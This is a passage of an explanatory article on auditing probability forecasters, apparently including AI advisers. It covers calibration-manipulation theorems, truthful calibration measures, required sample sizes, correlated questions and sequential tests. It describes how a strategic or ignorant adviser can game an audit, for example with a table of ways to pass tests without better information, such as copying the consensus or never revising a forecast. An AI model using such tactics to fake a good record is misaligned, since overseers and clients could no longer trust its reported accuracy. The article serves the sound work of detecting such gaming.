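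In the 400-question example, the consensus scored 0.10 worse on the declined questions than on the answered ones. At Dominus's rate, an average forecaster would score about 0.067 worse on the declined questions, but the adjustment would subtract an extra 0.10. The forecaster's adjusted score would be about 0.033 better on those questions, even with no difference in skill. A forecaster who declined easy questions would benefit from the adjustment.

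A forecaster who knows nothing could appear to be as good as the market by answering only the hardest questions. Saying 50% always scores 0.25. On questions with a market price of 50%, the market also scores 0.25, so the forecaster's adjusted score is zero. On the example's easy questions, the market averages 0.05, so the forecaster's adjusted score is 0.20, which is much worse.

Some of the 0.326 comes from luck, because the market's squared error depends on the outcome. If the market price is 90% and the event doesn't happen, the market scores 0.81, while a forecaster who said 80% scores 0.64. Nobody could choose questions by the market's error in advance. But Dominus also sorted questions by how far the price was from 50%, which doesn't depend on the outcome. The average adjusted score still differed by 0.035 between the most and least certain questions, twice the superforecasters' lead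 over the market.

Good forecasters have less to gain from this. Among the 90 entries that beat the market or were statistically indistinguishable from it, the difference was only 0.013. Dominus also found that the bias hadn't helped the superforecasters, whose lead rose from 0.0173 to 0.0179 after correcting for their mix of questions. ForecastBench's coverage rule prevents most deliberate selection, but an auditor who uses the same adjustment on a record without such a rule should expect some advisers to exploit the bias. Dominus's figures apply only to the market adjustment, but the two-way model could have a similar bias because it also assumes that a hard question adds the same amount to everyone's score.

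The auditor can reduce the problem by calculating the adviser's lead separately for easy and hard questions, then weighting each by its share of the offered list. The adviser in the example was 0.01 ahead of the consensus on average. If the whole lead came from the 75 hard questions they answered, they were 0.04 ahead on those, and their estimated lead over the full list is 0.015. If it all came from the 225 easy questions, they were about 0.013 ahead on those, and the estimate is 0.008. Both estimates assume that the adviser would do as well on the declined questions in each group as on the answered ones. If the adviser declined the questions they personally found hardest, the auditor could detect this only by requiring answers to a random sample of questions.

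## Why a forecaster who knows nothing can pass a calibration test

The tests described so far look for patterns that a gaming adviser leaves by accident. An adviser who knows the tests in advance can try to avoid those patterns, and can pass a calibration test without knowing anything about the events.

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra considered a forecaster who announces a probability of rain each day, having seen only the past weather and her own past forecasts. They measured her calibration error using a term from Murphy's split of the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. They proved that some randomised forecasting rule drives this error to zero on every possible sequence of wet and dry days, in the sense that for any ε above zero, the probability that the error is below ε eventually exceeds 1 − ε. The only randomness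 is in the forecaster's own choices. The result holds even if an adversary picks each day's weather after studying all her earlier forecasts, as long as he doesn't see that day's forecast first.

The forecaster has to randomise. If she followed a fixed rule, an enemy who controlled the weather could work out her next forecast, then make it rain whenever she was going to say less than 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Each forecast would be at least 50 percentage points from the observed frequency of rain on the days she gave it.

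Many economists didn't believe the theorem. According to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022), several journals rejected the paper that proved it without review because the result "cannot be true", and the paper took seven years to appear.

### How the trick works

To see the basic idea, suppose an auditor uses a weaker test, which checks only whether the average forecast matches the overall share of events that happen. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a rule that lets a forecaster pass this test without knowing anything about the events. She says 100% if events have so far happened more often than she forecast, 0% if they have happened less often, and 50% if the two are level. Her running total of errors never exceeds half an event, so after 100 questions her average forecast is within half a percentage point of the true share, even though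 her individual forecasts are worthless.

A forecaster whose 100% forecasts are often wrong would fail a calibration test. To pass, she has to balance her errors separately for each probability she uses. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) describes a simple way to do this by randomising between neighbouring forecasts.

Suppose the forecaster gives the chance of rain in multiples of 10%. So far, her 40% days have had two more wet days than she forecast, and her 50% days have had two fewer. She tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 50%. If it rains, the excess grows by 0.6 if she chose 40%, or the shortfall shrinks by 0.5 if she chose 50%. If it stays dry, the excess shrinks by 0.4 if she chose 40%, or the shortfall grows by 0.5 if she chose 50%. Rain or dry, the two gaps together grow by an average of only 0.05 of a day. At that rate, her forecasts would end up about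 5 percentage points from the observed frequencies, whatever the weather did. She can always find a suitable forecast or pair of neighbouring forecasts, because it can't rain too little on her 0% days or too much on her 100% days.

Hart's proof, which dates from 1995, is more general but doesn't produce a procedure. It treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who controls the weather:

1. Suppose the opponent has to announce his strategy first, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster can then calculate the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest permitted forecast. Over enough days, she will be calibrated to within the rounding and some bad luck.
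2. Von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to two-person games with finitely many strategies. If a player can secure a certain result after hearing the opponent's randomised strategy, she can also secure it without hearing it, by randomising herself.
3. So a single randomised strategy keeps the forecaster calibrated against every possible sequence of weather.

Hart also shows that after N³ forecasts, the expected gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is at most 1/N. The forecaster therefore needs at most 1,000 forecasts (760 by Hart's tighter calculation) to reduce the expected gap to 10 percentage points, and at most 8,000 to reduce it to 5. These limits hold even against a hostile opponent, so ordinary questions may require fewer forecasts.

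Checking more groups of questions delays a forecaster who knows nothing but doesn't stop her. If it rains every second day, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall, but the auditor can expose it by checking only the even-numbered days. If two wet days always alternate with two dry ones, that check fails, and the auditor has to look at the days that follow two dry ones. *Calibration*, a 2011 survey by Foster and Vohra, describes a more general result by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra. Given any list of rules for picking out days from past outcomes, even one containing every rule a computer could apply, some randomised procedure is eventually calibrated on all the groups at once. Breaking calibration down by difficulty or horizon therefore makes the test slower to pass but not impossible.

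Changing the scoring rule doesn't help either. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that when the calibration error vanishes under the Brier score, it also vanishes under every other bounded proper score.

### The same problem for other tests

The trouble isn't limited to calibration. Sandroni proved in 2003 that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that decides after a fixed number of periods and almost always accepts the truth. Olszewski and Sandroni extended this to tests that can reject at any time and never have to declare a pass. Their theorem has three conditions:

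- The test rejects a forecaster who reports the true probabilities with a chance of at most ε, whatever those probabilities are.
- The test uses only the outcomes so far and the forecasts actually made. It can't use what the forecaster would have said if events had gone differently.
- The forecaster knows the test.

Under these conditions, for any δ above zero, a forecaster who knows nothing about the events has a randomised strategy that passes with probability at least 1 − ε − δ on every sequence of outcomes. Shmaya (2008) removed the requirement that a rejection come after finitely many periods.

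A test with only one question shows how much the first condition limits the auditor. With ε at 5%, the auditor can reject a forecast of 97% if the event doesn't happen, because an honest forecaster who said 97% would fail only 3% of the time. But the auditor can't reject a forecast of 50% on either outcome, because an honest forecaster who said 50% would then fail at least half the time. An ignorant forecaster can therefore always pass by saying 50%. With more questions, a strategy that passes is harder to find, but the minimax argument shows that one exists.

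Fining advisers who fail the test doesn't solve the problem. Olszewski and Sandroni consider a contract that pays an adviser in advance and imposes a fine for failing. They show that, however large the fine, an ignorant adviser would accept any such contract that an informed one would, if the advance payment were even slightly higher. This is because the ignorant adviser can make their chance of failing almost as low as the informed adviser's.

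### Ways around the impossibility

Each way around this problem drops one of the assumptions. The auditor can ask for a complete theory in advance, meaning a forecast for every day after every possible history. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test of this kind that almost always accepts the true theory and that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing. No human adviser could write down such a theory for world politics, but an auditor with a frozen copy of an AI system could run it on invented histories and collect the forecasts that make up a small part of its theory.

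The auditor can also treat some patterns of events as implausible. Stewart shows that testing generally becomes possible if the auditor has prior beliefs about how events arise and accepts a small chance, under those beliefs, of failing a real expert. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) restricts forecasters to theories they can learn from data, and requires them to name a date by which they will have learned enough to give a sharp prediction.

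Comparing a forecaster with an informed rival is more useful in practice. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) compare two forecasters by multiplying the probabilities each gave to what happened. Suppose 35 of 50 events happen, and the informed forecaster said 70% each time while the ignorant one said 50%. The informed forecaster's product is about 61 times as large. If one of the two knows the true probabilities, no strategy gives the other more than a 5% chance of ever having a product 20 times as large. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also show that an ignorant forecaster is unlikely to win unless their forecasts are close to the truth in all but a fixed number of periods.

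Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, instead group the questions by the pair of forecasts each received. One group might be all the months in which one economist gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise and another gives 30%. Unemployment can't rise in both 40% and 30% of those months, so if the disagreement keeps recurring, at least one economist will fail. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. An ignorant one fails for all but a small set of possible truths, where "small" is meant in a topological sense and not as a probability.

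Both methods depend on someone being informed. If nobody is, Feinberg and Stewart's stricter version still fails all but one of the forecasters on most sequences. However, it can also fail a real expert, and it doesn't work if the forecasters coordinate their random choices. The forecasters should submit at the same time, because an adviser who sees a rival's forecasts can use them. A market consensus that everyone can see in advance is therefore a weaker comparison than a sealed forecast from an informed rival.

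Limits on computation can make some other tests harder for an ignorant forecaster to pass. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, working paper 2006, published in *Econometrica* in 2009) describes a test in which the outcomes, read as binary digits, can spell out a large number followed by its prime factors. The test fails a forecaster only if the factors are correct and the forecaster had given them a very low probability. Someone who knew the true probabilities would rarely fail. To always pass, an ignorant forecaster would have to be able to factor any number, which no known method does quickly. An ignorant forecaster can still pass a calibration test, because balancing the errors at eleven forecast values takes almost no computing power.

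Finally, the auditor can use the full Brier score, which rewards resolution as well as calibration. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every second day. One forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, and another always says 50%. Both have a calibration error of zero, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

*Calibration* points out that a good score doesn't validate a forecaster on its own, because the auditor doesn't know the best score available. A Brier score of 0.21 could come from perfect forecasts of events with a 70% chance, or from poor forecasts of predictable events. The score is informative only when compared with another forecaster's. An adviser can also use a rival's forecasts, through a method Foster and Hart call "calibeating". The adviser looks up the rival's forecast and reports how often events have happened when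 the rival said the same thing before. If the rival's 90% forecasts come true 70% of the time, the adviser says 70%. The adviser gets the rival's resolution and almost none of the rival's calibration error, without having studied the events.

### When honesty looks worse

A forecaster who knows the true probabilities can also improve a calibration score by lying. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies across groups of forecasts, weighted by the number in each.

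*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that works as follows with 300 questions. One hundred are fair coin tosses, 100 are events that certainly won't happen, and 100 are events that certainly will. The forecaster knows which are which. Suppose the tosses come first and only 45 land heads. An honest forecaster says 50%, then 0%, then 100%, and has an ECE of 5/300, or about 0.017, because there were five fewer heads than forecast. A strategic forecaster also says 50% for ten of the events that will certainly happen. The 50% group then contains 110 forecasts and 55 events that happened, so the ECE is zero. But clients have heard "50%" about ten things the forecaster knew would happen. The Brier score does get worse, rising from 0.083 to 0.092.

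The problem extends beyond this artificial example. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that for any independent events whose probabilities aren't too close to 0 or 1, an honest forecaster's total smooth calibration error, a common measure, grows with the square root of the number of questions. A strategic forecaster can keep this error to a power of the logarithm of that number, which grows far more slowly.

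A forecaster can also improve their score without seeing any outcomes. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that, on several standard measures including ECE, replacing every forecast with the forecaster's average never makes the score worse. Suppose ten events have probabilities of 41%, 43% and so on up to 59%. Each honest forecast forms its own group, where the observed frequency can only be 0% or 100%, so the expected ECE is about 49 points. Forecasting 50% every time puts all ten events in one group and reduces the expected ECE to about 12 points. An auditor who grouped forecasts by exact value would therefore give the adviser a better score for leaving out information about individual events.

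The same paper shows that a measure can avoid this completely if the forecaster submits every forecast before any outcome is known. One way to see why is to measure each group's gap as a number of events and square it. If the forecaster is honest and the questions are independent, the expected sum of these squares is the same however the forecasts are grouped. Moving a forecast to another group therefore gains nothing, and misreporting adds a bias.

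A forecaster who sees outcomes between forecasts can react to them, which removes that protection. To remedy this, Haghtalab and colleagues calculate smooth calibration error on a random subset of the questions, including each with probability one half, and average over all possible subsets. The forecaster can't correct every subset at once. In the coin example, the gap over the whole record is five events for the honest forecaster and zero for the strategic one. Over a random subset, the typical gaps are about 3.5 and 2.6. Lying still helps a little, but an honest forecaster's score is always within a constant factor of the best possible.

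Later work has tried to improve on a constant factor. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) studies measures based on the losses of clients who act on the forecasts, and notes that one of them, U-calibration, also rewards misreporting. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no measure can be perfectly truthful when outcomes arrive one at a time if it must also separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts in long records. Dewasurendra independently proved related results.

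The simplest case has a run of fair coin tosses followed by an equal number of events that are certain to happen, for example ten of each. There is a 1 in 1,024 chance that every toss lands tails, in which case an honest forecaster who gave heads a 50% chance each time looks badly calibrated. If the forecaster keeps saying 50% for the ten certain events, then ten of the twenty events given a 50% chance happen, and the record looks perfectly calibrated. In a long enough record, any measure that ignores the order of the questions and gives better scores to calibrated records will reward this. The full proof also covers measures that depend on order.

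But Gokul and colleagues construct measures under which a forecaster gains almost nothing by lying, and the possible gain shrinks nearly exponentially as the record grows. An auditor can imitate their method by ignoring any calibration error small enough to be bad luck, then adding a small multiple of the Brier score. If the auditor ignored an ECE below 0.03 in the coin example, both forecasters would have a calibration error of zero, and the Brier term would put the honest one ahead.

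### An adviser who knows the audit

An adviser who has read a published list of tests could prepare for most of them.

| Test | How to satisfy it without better information |
|---|---|
| Calibration, overall or by difficulty and horizon | Randomise between neighbouring forecasts to balance past errors in each group |
| Error regression and G | Copy the consensus, or adjust new deviations to offset past errors |
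| Revision and movement tests | Make one calibrated forecast per question and never revise it |
| Difficulty of declined questions | Decline some easy questions as well |
| Score against the consensus | Copy it for a tie; beating it reliably takes information |

The movement test fails because an adviser can choose never to revise a forecast. The only movement is then from the forecast to the outcome, and the excess movement is exactly the quantity in Spiegelhalter's calibration test, so an adviser who can pass that test can also pass the movement test.

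The theorem also applies to combinations of tests. Suppose an auditor uses ten tests, each with a 0.5% false alarm rate. An honest adviser passes all ten at least 95% of the time. If the tests meet the three conditions, some strategy that requires no knowledge also passes all ten with a probability of almost 95%. The theorem doesn't apply to a test that requires the adviser to beat the consensus. Such a test breaks the first condition, because an honest adviser will fail it when the consensus is already right.

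Keeping the choice of test secret helps only if the adviser can't work out the odds of each test being chosen. If the auditor rolls a die to choose from a published list, the adviser can treat the die and the list as one known test, and the theorem still applies. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that no ignorant strategy can guarantee even a small chance of passing every test that meets their first two conditions, even with ε as high as 50%. An informed adviser can just report honestly, so they don't need to know which test is coming. The auditor should still write down the tests and seal them before seeing the record, or the adviser could fairly complain that the auditor chose them to get a particular result.

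Withholding information about the questions is often more practical. An adviser who doesn't know which questions the auditor will score will find it harder to repair a bad run with a few deliberate misreports. Collecting every forecast before the first question settles is a stronger safeguard, because the adviser can't balance past errors without knowing what they were. An adviser who knows the base rate can still look calibrated under these rules, so the auditor also needs a sealed set of forecasts from a well-informed rival on the same questions.

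## How many forecasts the tests need

An adviser who games their record can pass these tests without trying to evade them if the record is short. Before collecting any data, an auditor should work out how many forecasts are needed to detect the amount of gaming that matters to the client. By convention, a test may have a 5% chance of flagging an honest adviser and should have an 80% chance, called its power, of detecting gaming of that size.

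A two-sided test at the 5% level flags an adviser when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from its honest value. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true value has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in all. The standard error of an average of n independent results is their standard deviation divided by √n, so

n = 2.80² × variance / effect² ≈ 7.85 × variance / effect².

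An effect half as large therefore takes four times as many forecasts to detect.

### Herding and exaggeration

The error regression has an expected slope of 1/b − 1, where b is the shading factor. If honest deviations from the consensus have a standard deviation of s, the reported ones have a standard deviation of bs. The standard error of the slope is then σ/(bs√n), where σ² is the outcome variance, the average of p(1 − p) over the events' true probabilities. Dividing the slope by its standard error gives (1 − b)s√n/σ, and setting the size of this to 2.80 gives

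n = 7.85σ² / [(1 − b)s]².

Suppose σ² is 0.16, as it is for events with a true chance of 80% or 20%, and honest deviations are typically about 10 percentage points, so s is 0.1. Detecting an adviser who halves every deviation (b = 0.5) then takes about 500 forecasts. Detecting one who trims each deviation by a fifth (b = 0.8) takes about 3,100. Detecting one who exaggerates by a factor of 2.4, Zitzewitz's estimate for American stock analysts, takes about 64. That last number is too low for probability forecasts, because probabilities must stay between 0% and 100%, and a forecaster often can't turn a 10-point deviation into a 24-point one.

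Detecting an adviser who halves every deviation takes four times as many forecasts as detecting one who doubles every deviation. The slope is twice as steep when deviations are halved, but herding shrinks the deviations that the auditor needs to estimate it. Under these assumptions, an 80% chance of detecting herding requires at least about 126 forecasts, however severe the herding is.

Advisers who disagree with the consensus rarely or only slightly are the hardest to test. If honest deviations are typically 5 points instead of 10, detecting b = 0.5 takes about 2,000 forecasts, and at 2 points it takes about 12,600. If an adviser agrees with the consensus on nine questions out of ten and has an honest deviation of about 10 points on the tenth, the auditor needs about 5,000 forecasts to collect 500 disagreements.

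Easy questions add little for the same reason. If honest deviations are only about 2 points when the consensus is 97%, detecting b = 0.5 takes about 2,300 forecasts, even though the low outcome variance, about 0.03, helps the auditor.

The table shows what a test could detect with 80% power in records of some real sizes if the questions were independent, σ² were 0.16 and s were 0.1.

| Record | Settled questions | Smallest detectable exaggeration | Mildest detectable herding |
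|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, ForecastBench market questions | 57 | b = 2.5 | None |
| Alur and colleagues, live markets | 64 | b = 2.4 | None |
| Alur and colleagues, liquid markets | 322 | b = 1.6 | b = 0.4 |
| Bosse and colleagues, AI-written questions | 1,494 | b = 1.3 | b = 0.7 |

Small records also make it hard to compare scores. Alur and colleagues ran their forecasting system on 64 open markets in August 2025 and said this was too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's. On their larger set of liquid markets, the system's Brier score was about 0.015 worse than the market price's. If the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 per market, detecting a gap that size takes about 785 independent markets. With 64, the standard error is 0.019, larger than the gap.

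### Calibration in several groups

Suppose that events an adviser puts at 70% happen 60% of the time. The variance of each outcome is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the error is 0.1, so an auditor needs about 165 forecasts of 70% to detect it. Detecting a 5-point error takes about 660. The auditor needs this many because they see only whether each event happened, and either result is quite likely at both 60% and 70%. Bosse and colleagues use the same two probabilities to explain why evaluating forecasters takes so many questions.

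These numbers apply to a single group of questions. If the auditor wants to check easy and hard questions separately at three horizons, there are six groups. Detecting a 10-point error in each group takes about 990 forecasts in total, and detecting a 5-point error takes about 4,000. The total is higher if the groups differ in size. If only 5% of an adviser's forecasts are on hard, long-range questions, the auditor needs 3,300 forecasts to get 165 of those.

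Comparing two groups takes more data than testing one, because both results are uncertain. To detect a 10-point difference between the errors on hard and easy questions, the auditor needs about 330 forecasts in each group. An auditor with a few hundred forecasts should therefore choose one comparison in advance. Fitting one recalibration slope to all the forecasts also uses the data better than testing each probability separately.

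### Rare failures

Overconfidence about near-certainties can badly hurt a client who relies on the forecasts, but it produces few misses for a test to detect. Suppose an adviser says 99% about events that happen 95% of the time. In 100 such forecasts, an honest adviser would average one miss, while this one would average five. If the auditor flags anyone with at least four misses, the test catches the overconfident adviser about 74% of the time and wrongly flags an honest one about 1.8% of the time. Lowering the cut-off to three would raise the false alarm rate to about 8%. With 200 forecasts and a cut-off of six, the test catches the overconfident adviser about 94% of the time.

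An error in recording an outcome can look like a miss. When a human expert checked 100 questions that Bosse and colleagues had settled automatically, two had the wrong outcome and the system should have cancelled two others. If 2% of outcomes are wrong, an honest adviser's 99% forecasts will appear to miss about 3% of the time. The chance of at least four apparent misses in 100 forecasts then rises from 1.8% to about 34%. The auditor can avoid most of these false alarms by checking every apparent miss by hand. The expert took an average of 13 minutes per question, so checking four would take less than an hour.

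Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, describe how a manager with no skill can imitate a skilled one by selling options that pay out only if an unlikely event occurs. The income from the options raises the fund's return in most years, but the fund loses everything if the event occurs. A fair bet that either adds 10% to the fund or loses all of it succeeds with a probability of 1/1.1, or about 91%. A manager who makes this bet every year therefore has a 38.6% chance of beating the benchmark by 10% a year for ten years, and until the crash the returns are identical to a skilled manager's.

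Foster and Young calculate that an unskilled manager who runs a $100 million fund this way, with a 2% management fee and a 20% bonus, can expect to earn more than $40 million over ten years. Delaying the bonus until the end of the ten years doesn't remove the incentive, because the larger bonus from a decade of apparent growth makes up for the risk of a crash.

Penalties fail because any penalty large enough to deter an unskilled manager would also deter a skilled one. Suppose each manager has to deposit money and forfeits it if the fund crashes. For every dollar deposited, a skilled manager gives up the $1.59 in excess returns she could have earned by investing it herself for ten years. An unskilled manager has a 61.4% chance of losing the dollar and a 38.6% chance of earning the fee, so he breaks even if the fee is $1.59. The published version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*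 (2010), concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers based on their past returns alone.

An adviser who says 99% about 95% events is taking a similar risk. The adviser has a 36% chance of getting through 20 such forecasts without a miss, and each success scores 0.0001, compared with 0.0025 for an honest 95%. But a forecast record is easier to test than a history of returns, because the adviser has to state the risk. A hundred forecasts of 99% should include about one miss, whereas nobody can tell from a fund's returns alone how likely it was to crash.

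An ordinary significance test can be badly wrong if it ignores failures that haven't happened yet. In *A Markov Test for Alpha*, Foster, Stine and Young (2011) constructed a fund that tracked the American stock market and made a bet every six months that had a 98% chance of adding 2% and otherwise bankrupted it. A standard test of whether the fund beat the market gave a t-statistic of 17.05, which is highly significant. Their own test gave a p-value of 0.14. It rejects luck as the explanation at the 5% level only if the fund has grown at least twentyfold after adjusting for the market. A dollar put through a series of fair bets still has an expected final value of a dollar, so the chance of ending with at least $20 can't exceed 5%.

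### When 500 forecasts are worth fewer

The sample sizes above assume independent results, but questions often depend on the same events. Suppose the record consists of groups of k related questions, and the results within each group have a correlation of ρ. The effective sample size is

n / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

With 50 groups of ten questions and a correlation of 0.2 within each group, 500 forecasts carry as much information as about 179 independent ones. Adding more questions to the same groups would never raise that number above 250.

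Questions can be quite different and still have correlated results. Bosse and colleagues found that only 2% of the question pairs they sampled within topics were quite similar. But their set includes questions on whether the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season would have at least 15 named storms and at least four major hurricanes, and a busy season would make both more likely. The set has 1,499 questions across twelve topics, with 29 to 337 in each. If results within topics had a correlation of only 0.05, the full set would provide about as much information as 150 independent questions.

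Which correlation matters depends on the test. The herding regression averages the product of the adviser's deviation and error, so correlated outcomes matter most when the adviser takes the same side on related questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2023 who picks a winner of the 2024 presidential election and answers every question about American politics in 2025 as if that candidate had won. The forecaster's record then depends largely on one election, however many questions it includes.

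Repeated forecasts of one event have the same problem. Alur and colleagues created 1,610 questions by asking about 322 markets on five dates each. If the five results for a market have a correlation of 0.8, the full set provides about as much information as 383 independent questions. Treating all 1,610 as independent would make the standard errors about half as large as they should be. The auditor can avoid this by grouping the forecasts by market when calculating standard errors.

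Forecasts also overlap in time. Two successive monthly forecasts of the exchange rate a year ahead have eleven months of news in common. If a forecaster makes n monthly forecasts, each h months ahead, the effective sample is roughly n/h. Allayioti and Garratt report an average of 135 monthly forecasts per forecaster for the yen, and 44 each for the Norwegian and Swedish currencies. At a twelve-month horizon, 135 forecasts are equivalent to only about 11 independent ones. They included forecasters with as few as ten observations, though they repeated the analysis with a minimum of 30.

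Running many tests also raises the data needed, though by less than one might expect. Foster and colleagues note that if 100 mutual funds are tested at the 5% level and none can beat the market, about five will still look significant. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. Foster and colleagues calculated a p-value of 0.00095 for Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, but if it was the best of 500 stocks, the corrected value is 0.475.

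For k tests, the 7.85 in the sample-size formula becomes (z + 0.84)², where z is the cut-off in standard errors for a false alarm rate of 5%/k. Ten tests multiply the required sample by about 1.7, and 500 tests multiply it by about 2.9. Detecting b = 0.5 would take about 850 forecasts with ten tests and 1,430 per adviser with 500. k includes every test the auditor runs, even those with no significant result. If all 527 ForecastBench entries that Dominus tested had been only as good as the market price, about 13 would have appeared significantly better without a correction.

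### Checking results as they arrive

If an auditor applies an ordinary test to a record each month and stops when something looks wrong, the risk of a false alarm is much higher than with a single test. Testing an honest adviser at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of forecasts gives about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. With twenty batches, the chance is about 25%.

Rankings can also mislead people who check them at a convenient moment. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind models beat the superforecaster median on the benchmark's preliminary board in March 2026, but only one still did in April, after more questions had settled. Good Judgment called the earlier result "noise in a small sample". But by July the Forecasting Research Institute counted 17 AI submissions above the superforecasters on that board,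 so the April reversal was no better a guide to the longer trend than the March result.

A test run only at the end can miss biases that cancel out. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes a weather forecaster who plans to check a new model after a year. If the model is biased one way for six months and the other way for the next six, the final test may find nothing. But if she looks halfway through and stops because of what she sees, an ordinary p-value is no longer valid.

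Their solution resembles a series of bets against the forecaster. The auditor starts with 1 and, after each outcome, multiplies it by a number whose expected value is at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. If they are, the chance that the running product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the auditor can check it after every outcome and reject calibration as soon as it reaches 20. Arnold and colleagues developed such tests for forecasts that give a full probability distribution, such as one for tomorrow's temperature.

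The calculation for yes/no questions is simpler. Suppose an adviser says 70% and the auditor suspects that the true figure is 60%. The auditor multiplies the total by 0.6/0.7 if the event happens and by 0.4/0.3 if it doesn't. If 70% is correct, the expected multiplier is

0.7 × (0.6/0.7) + 0.3 × (0.4/0.3) = 1.

If the true chance is 60%, the total takes about 140 forecasts on average to reach 20, and has an 80% chance of reaching it within about 200. A fixed-sample test that also looked only for overconfidence would need about 135 forecasts for the same power. The auditor can stop early if the total rises quickly, but has to wait longer if chance keeps it low.

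The auditor also has to bet on roughly the right alternative. If the true chance is 65%, a bet on 60% hardly grows. Arnold and colleagues therefore use past results to choose each new bet, and they don't bet on the first ten outcomes because so little data would make the choice unreliable.

The tests need a correction when forecast horizons overlap. An adviser who forecasts three months ahead every month doesn't yet know the results of the last two forecasts when making the next one. Arnold and colleagues divide such a record into three series, each containing every third forecast, and keep a separate total for each. To be able to stop at any time with a 5% false alarm rate, the auditor averages the highest value each total has reached and waits for that average to pass about 60 instead of 20. With twelve series, the threshold is about 135.

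A similar method can compare an adviser with a rival or the consensus. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, calculate a confidence interval for the average difference in score that remains valid however often the auditor checks it, without assuming that the forecasters' relative skill stays constant. Henzi and Ziegel had earlier developed a sequential test of the hypothesis that one forecaster is at least as good as the other on every occasion. Rejecting that hypothesis shows only that the other was better at some point, which is less useful to a client choosing between them.

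Choe and Ramdas applied their method to 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. Las Vegas betting odds were more accurate than forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight, but this became clear only after about 10,000 games, roughly four seasons. It takes many games to tell apart two forecasters this close. In four of the seven games of the 2019 World Series, their probabilities differed by less than 4 percentage points. If one forecaster correctly gives 50% for a series of evenly matched games and another is always 3 percentage points off, their Brier scores differ by 0.0009 on average. Even a test with a fixed sample size would need about 8,700 games to detect that difference.

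Sequential tests are valid only if the auditor makes every adjustment before seeing the outcome. Foster and colleagues give the example of a fund that doubled its exposure to the stock market from 1926 to mid-1968, then bet against the market just as heavily until 2010. Over the whole period its returns had no correlation with the market, so the usual adjustment left them unchanged. By 1968 the fund had grown 226-fold, and a test based on its highest value would have rejected luck as the explanation with a p-value of 0.0044, even though the manager had no skill. The adjustment used data from after 1968, so the fund's earlier gains weren't a series of fair bets. An auditor of forecasts would make the same mistake by using later results to adjust each score for question difficulty.

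### What a positive result means

The probability that a flagged adviser is gaming their record depends on how common gaming is, and it can be far below 95% even when the result is significant at the 5% level. Suppose 100 of 1,000 advisers game their records. A test with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate flags 80 of them, along with 45 of the 900 honest advisers, so 64% of the flagged advisers are gaming. If only 10 of the 1,000 were gaming, the share would be about 14%.

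A short record makes this worse because it lowers the test's power. If the test had only 20% power, it would flag 20 of the 100 gamers and still flag 45 honest advisers, so fewer than a third of its flags would be correct. Reducing the false alarm rate helps more than raising the power. With 80% power and a 1% false alarm rate, about 90% of flags would be correct when one adviser in ten is gaming. However, detecting a given amount of gaming would then take about 50% more forecasts.

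The auditor can also repeat the test on new questions. Of the original 125 flagged advisers, about 64 gamers and two honest advisers would fail again, so about 97% of those who failed twice would be gaming. Retesting works only if chance caused the first false alarms. Suppose that 180 of the 900 honest advisers are overconfident enough for the test to flag 80% of them. The first round then flags 80 gamers and 180 honest advisers, of whom 144 are overconfident. After a second round, only about 35% of those who failed twice are gaming, because overconfident advisers remain overconfident on new questions, just as gamers continue to game.

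### When more data cannot help

More forecasts may help an auditor tell whether b is 0.8 or 1, but no number of forecasts can show why an adviser's deviations are too large. Suppose the regression gives an apparent shading factor of 1.5. Under the earlier assumptions, the 95% interval is roughly 1.0 to 2.0 with 500 forecasts and 1.45 to 1.55 with 50,000. The larger sample shows that the forecasts are too far from the consensus, but the auditor still can't tell whether the adviser is deliberately exaggerating or sincerely overconfident.

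Economists call this a lack of identification. If two explanations give every possible record the same probability, no record can favor one over the other. A sequential test that bets on strategy against overconfidence would multiply its total by exactly 1 after every outcome, so the total would never grow.

The distinction may not matter to every client. Foster and Young point out that investors end up with essentially the same result whether a manager deceives them or has deceived himself. A client who only wants better probabilities can reduce the adviser's deviations by a third in either case. Motive matters more to a client deciding whether to trust the adviser on new questions, because a strategic adviser may change tactics when the incentives change.

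The auditor cannot identify the motive by collecting more forecasts of the same kind, and needs other evidence, such as a change in incentives like the brokerage mergers described earlier.

### Asking an AI system again

An AI adviser can answer thousands of questions, so a shortage of forecasts is much easier to fix. Bosse and colleagues used AI agents to turn 2,500 news articles and company analyses into 1,499 questions in less than a week, all due to settle by the end of 2025, within about three months. A set that size would be enough to detect b = 0.5 even if correlation reduced its effective size by two thirds. The questions had no market price, but an auditor could show the adviser the average forecast of several other models and use that as the consensus.

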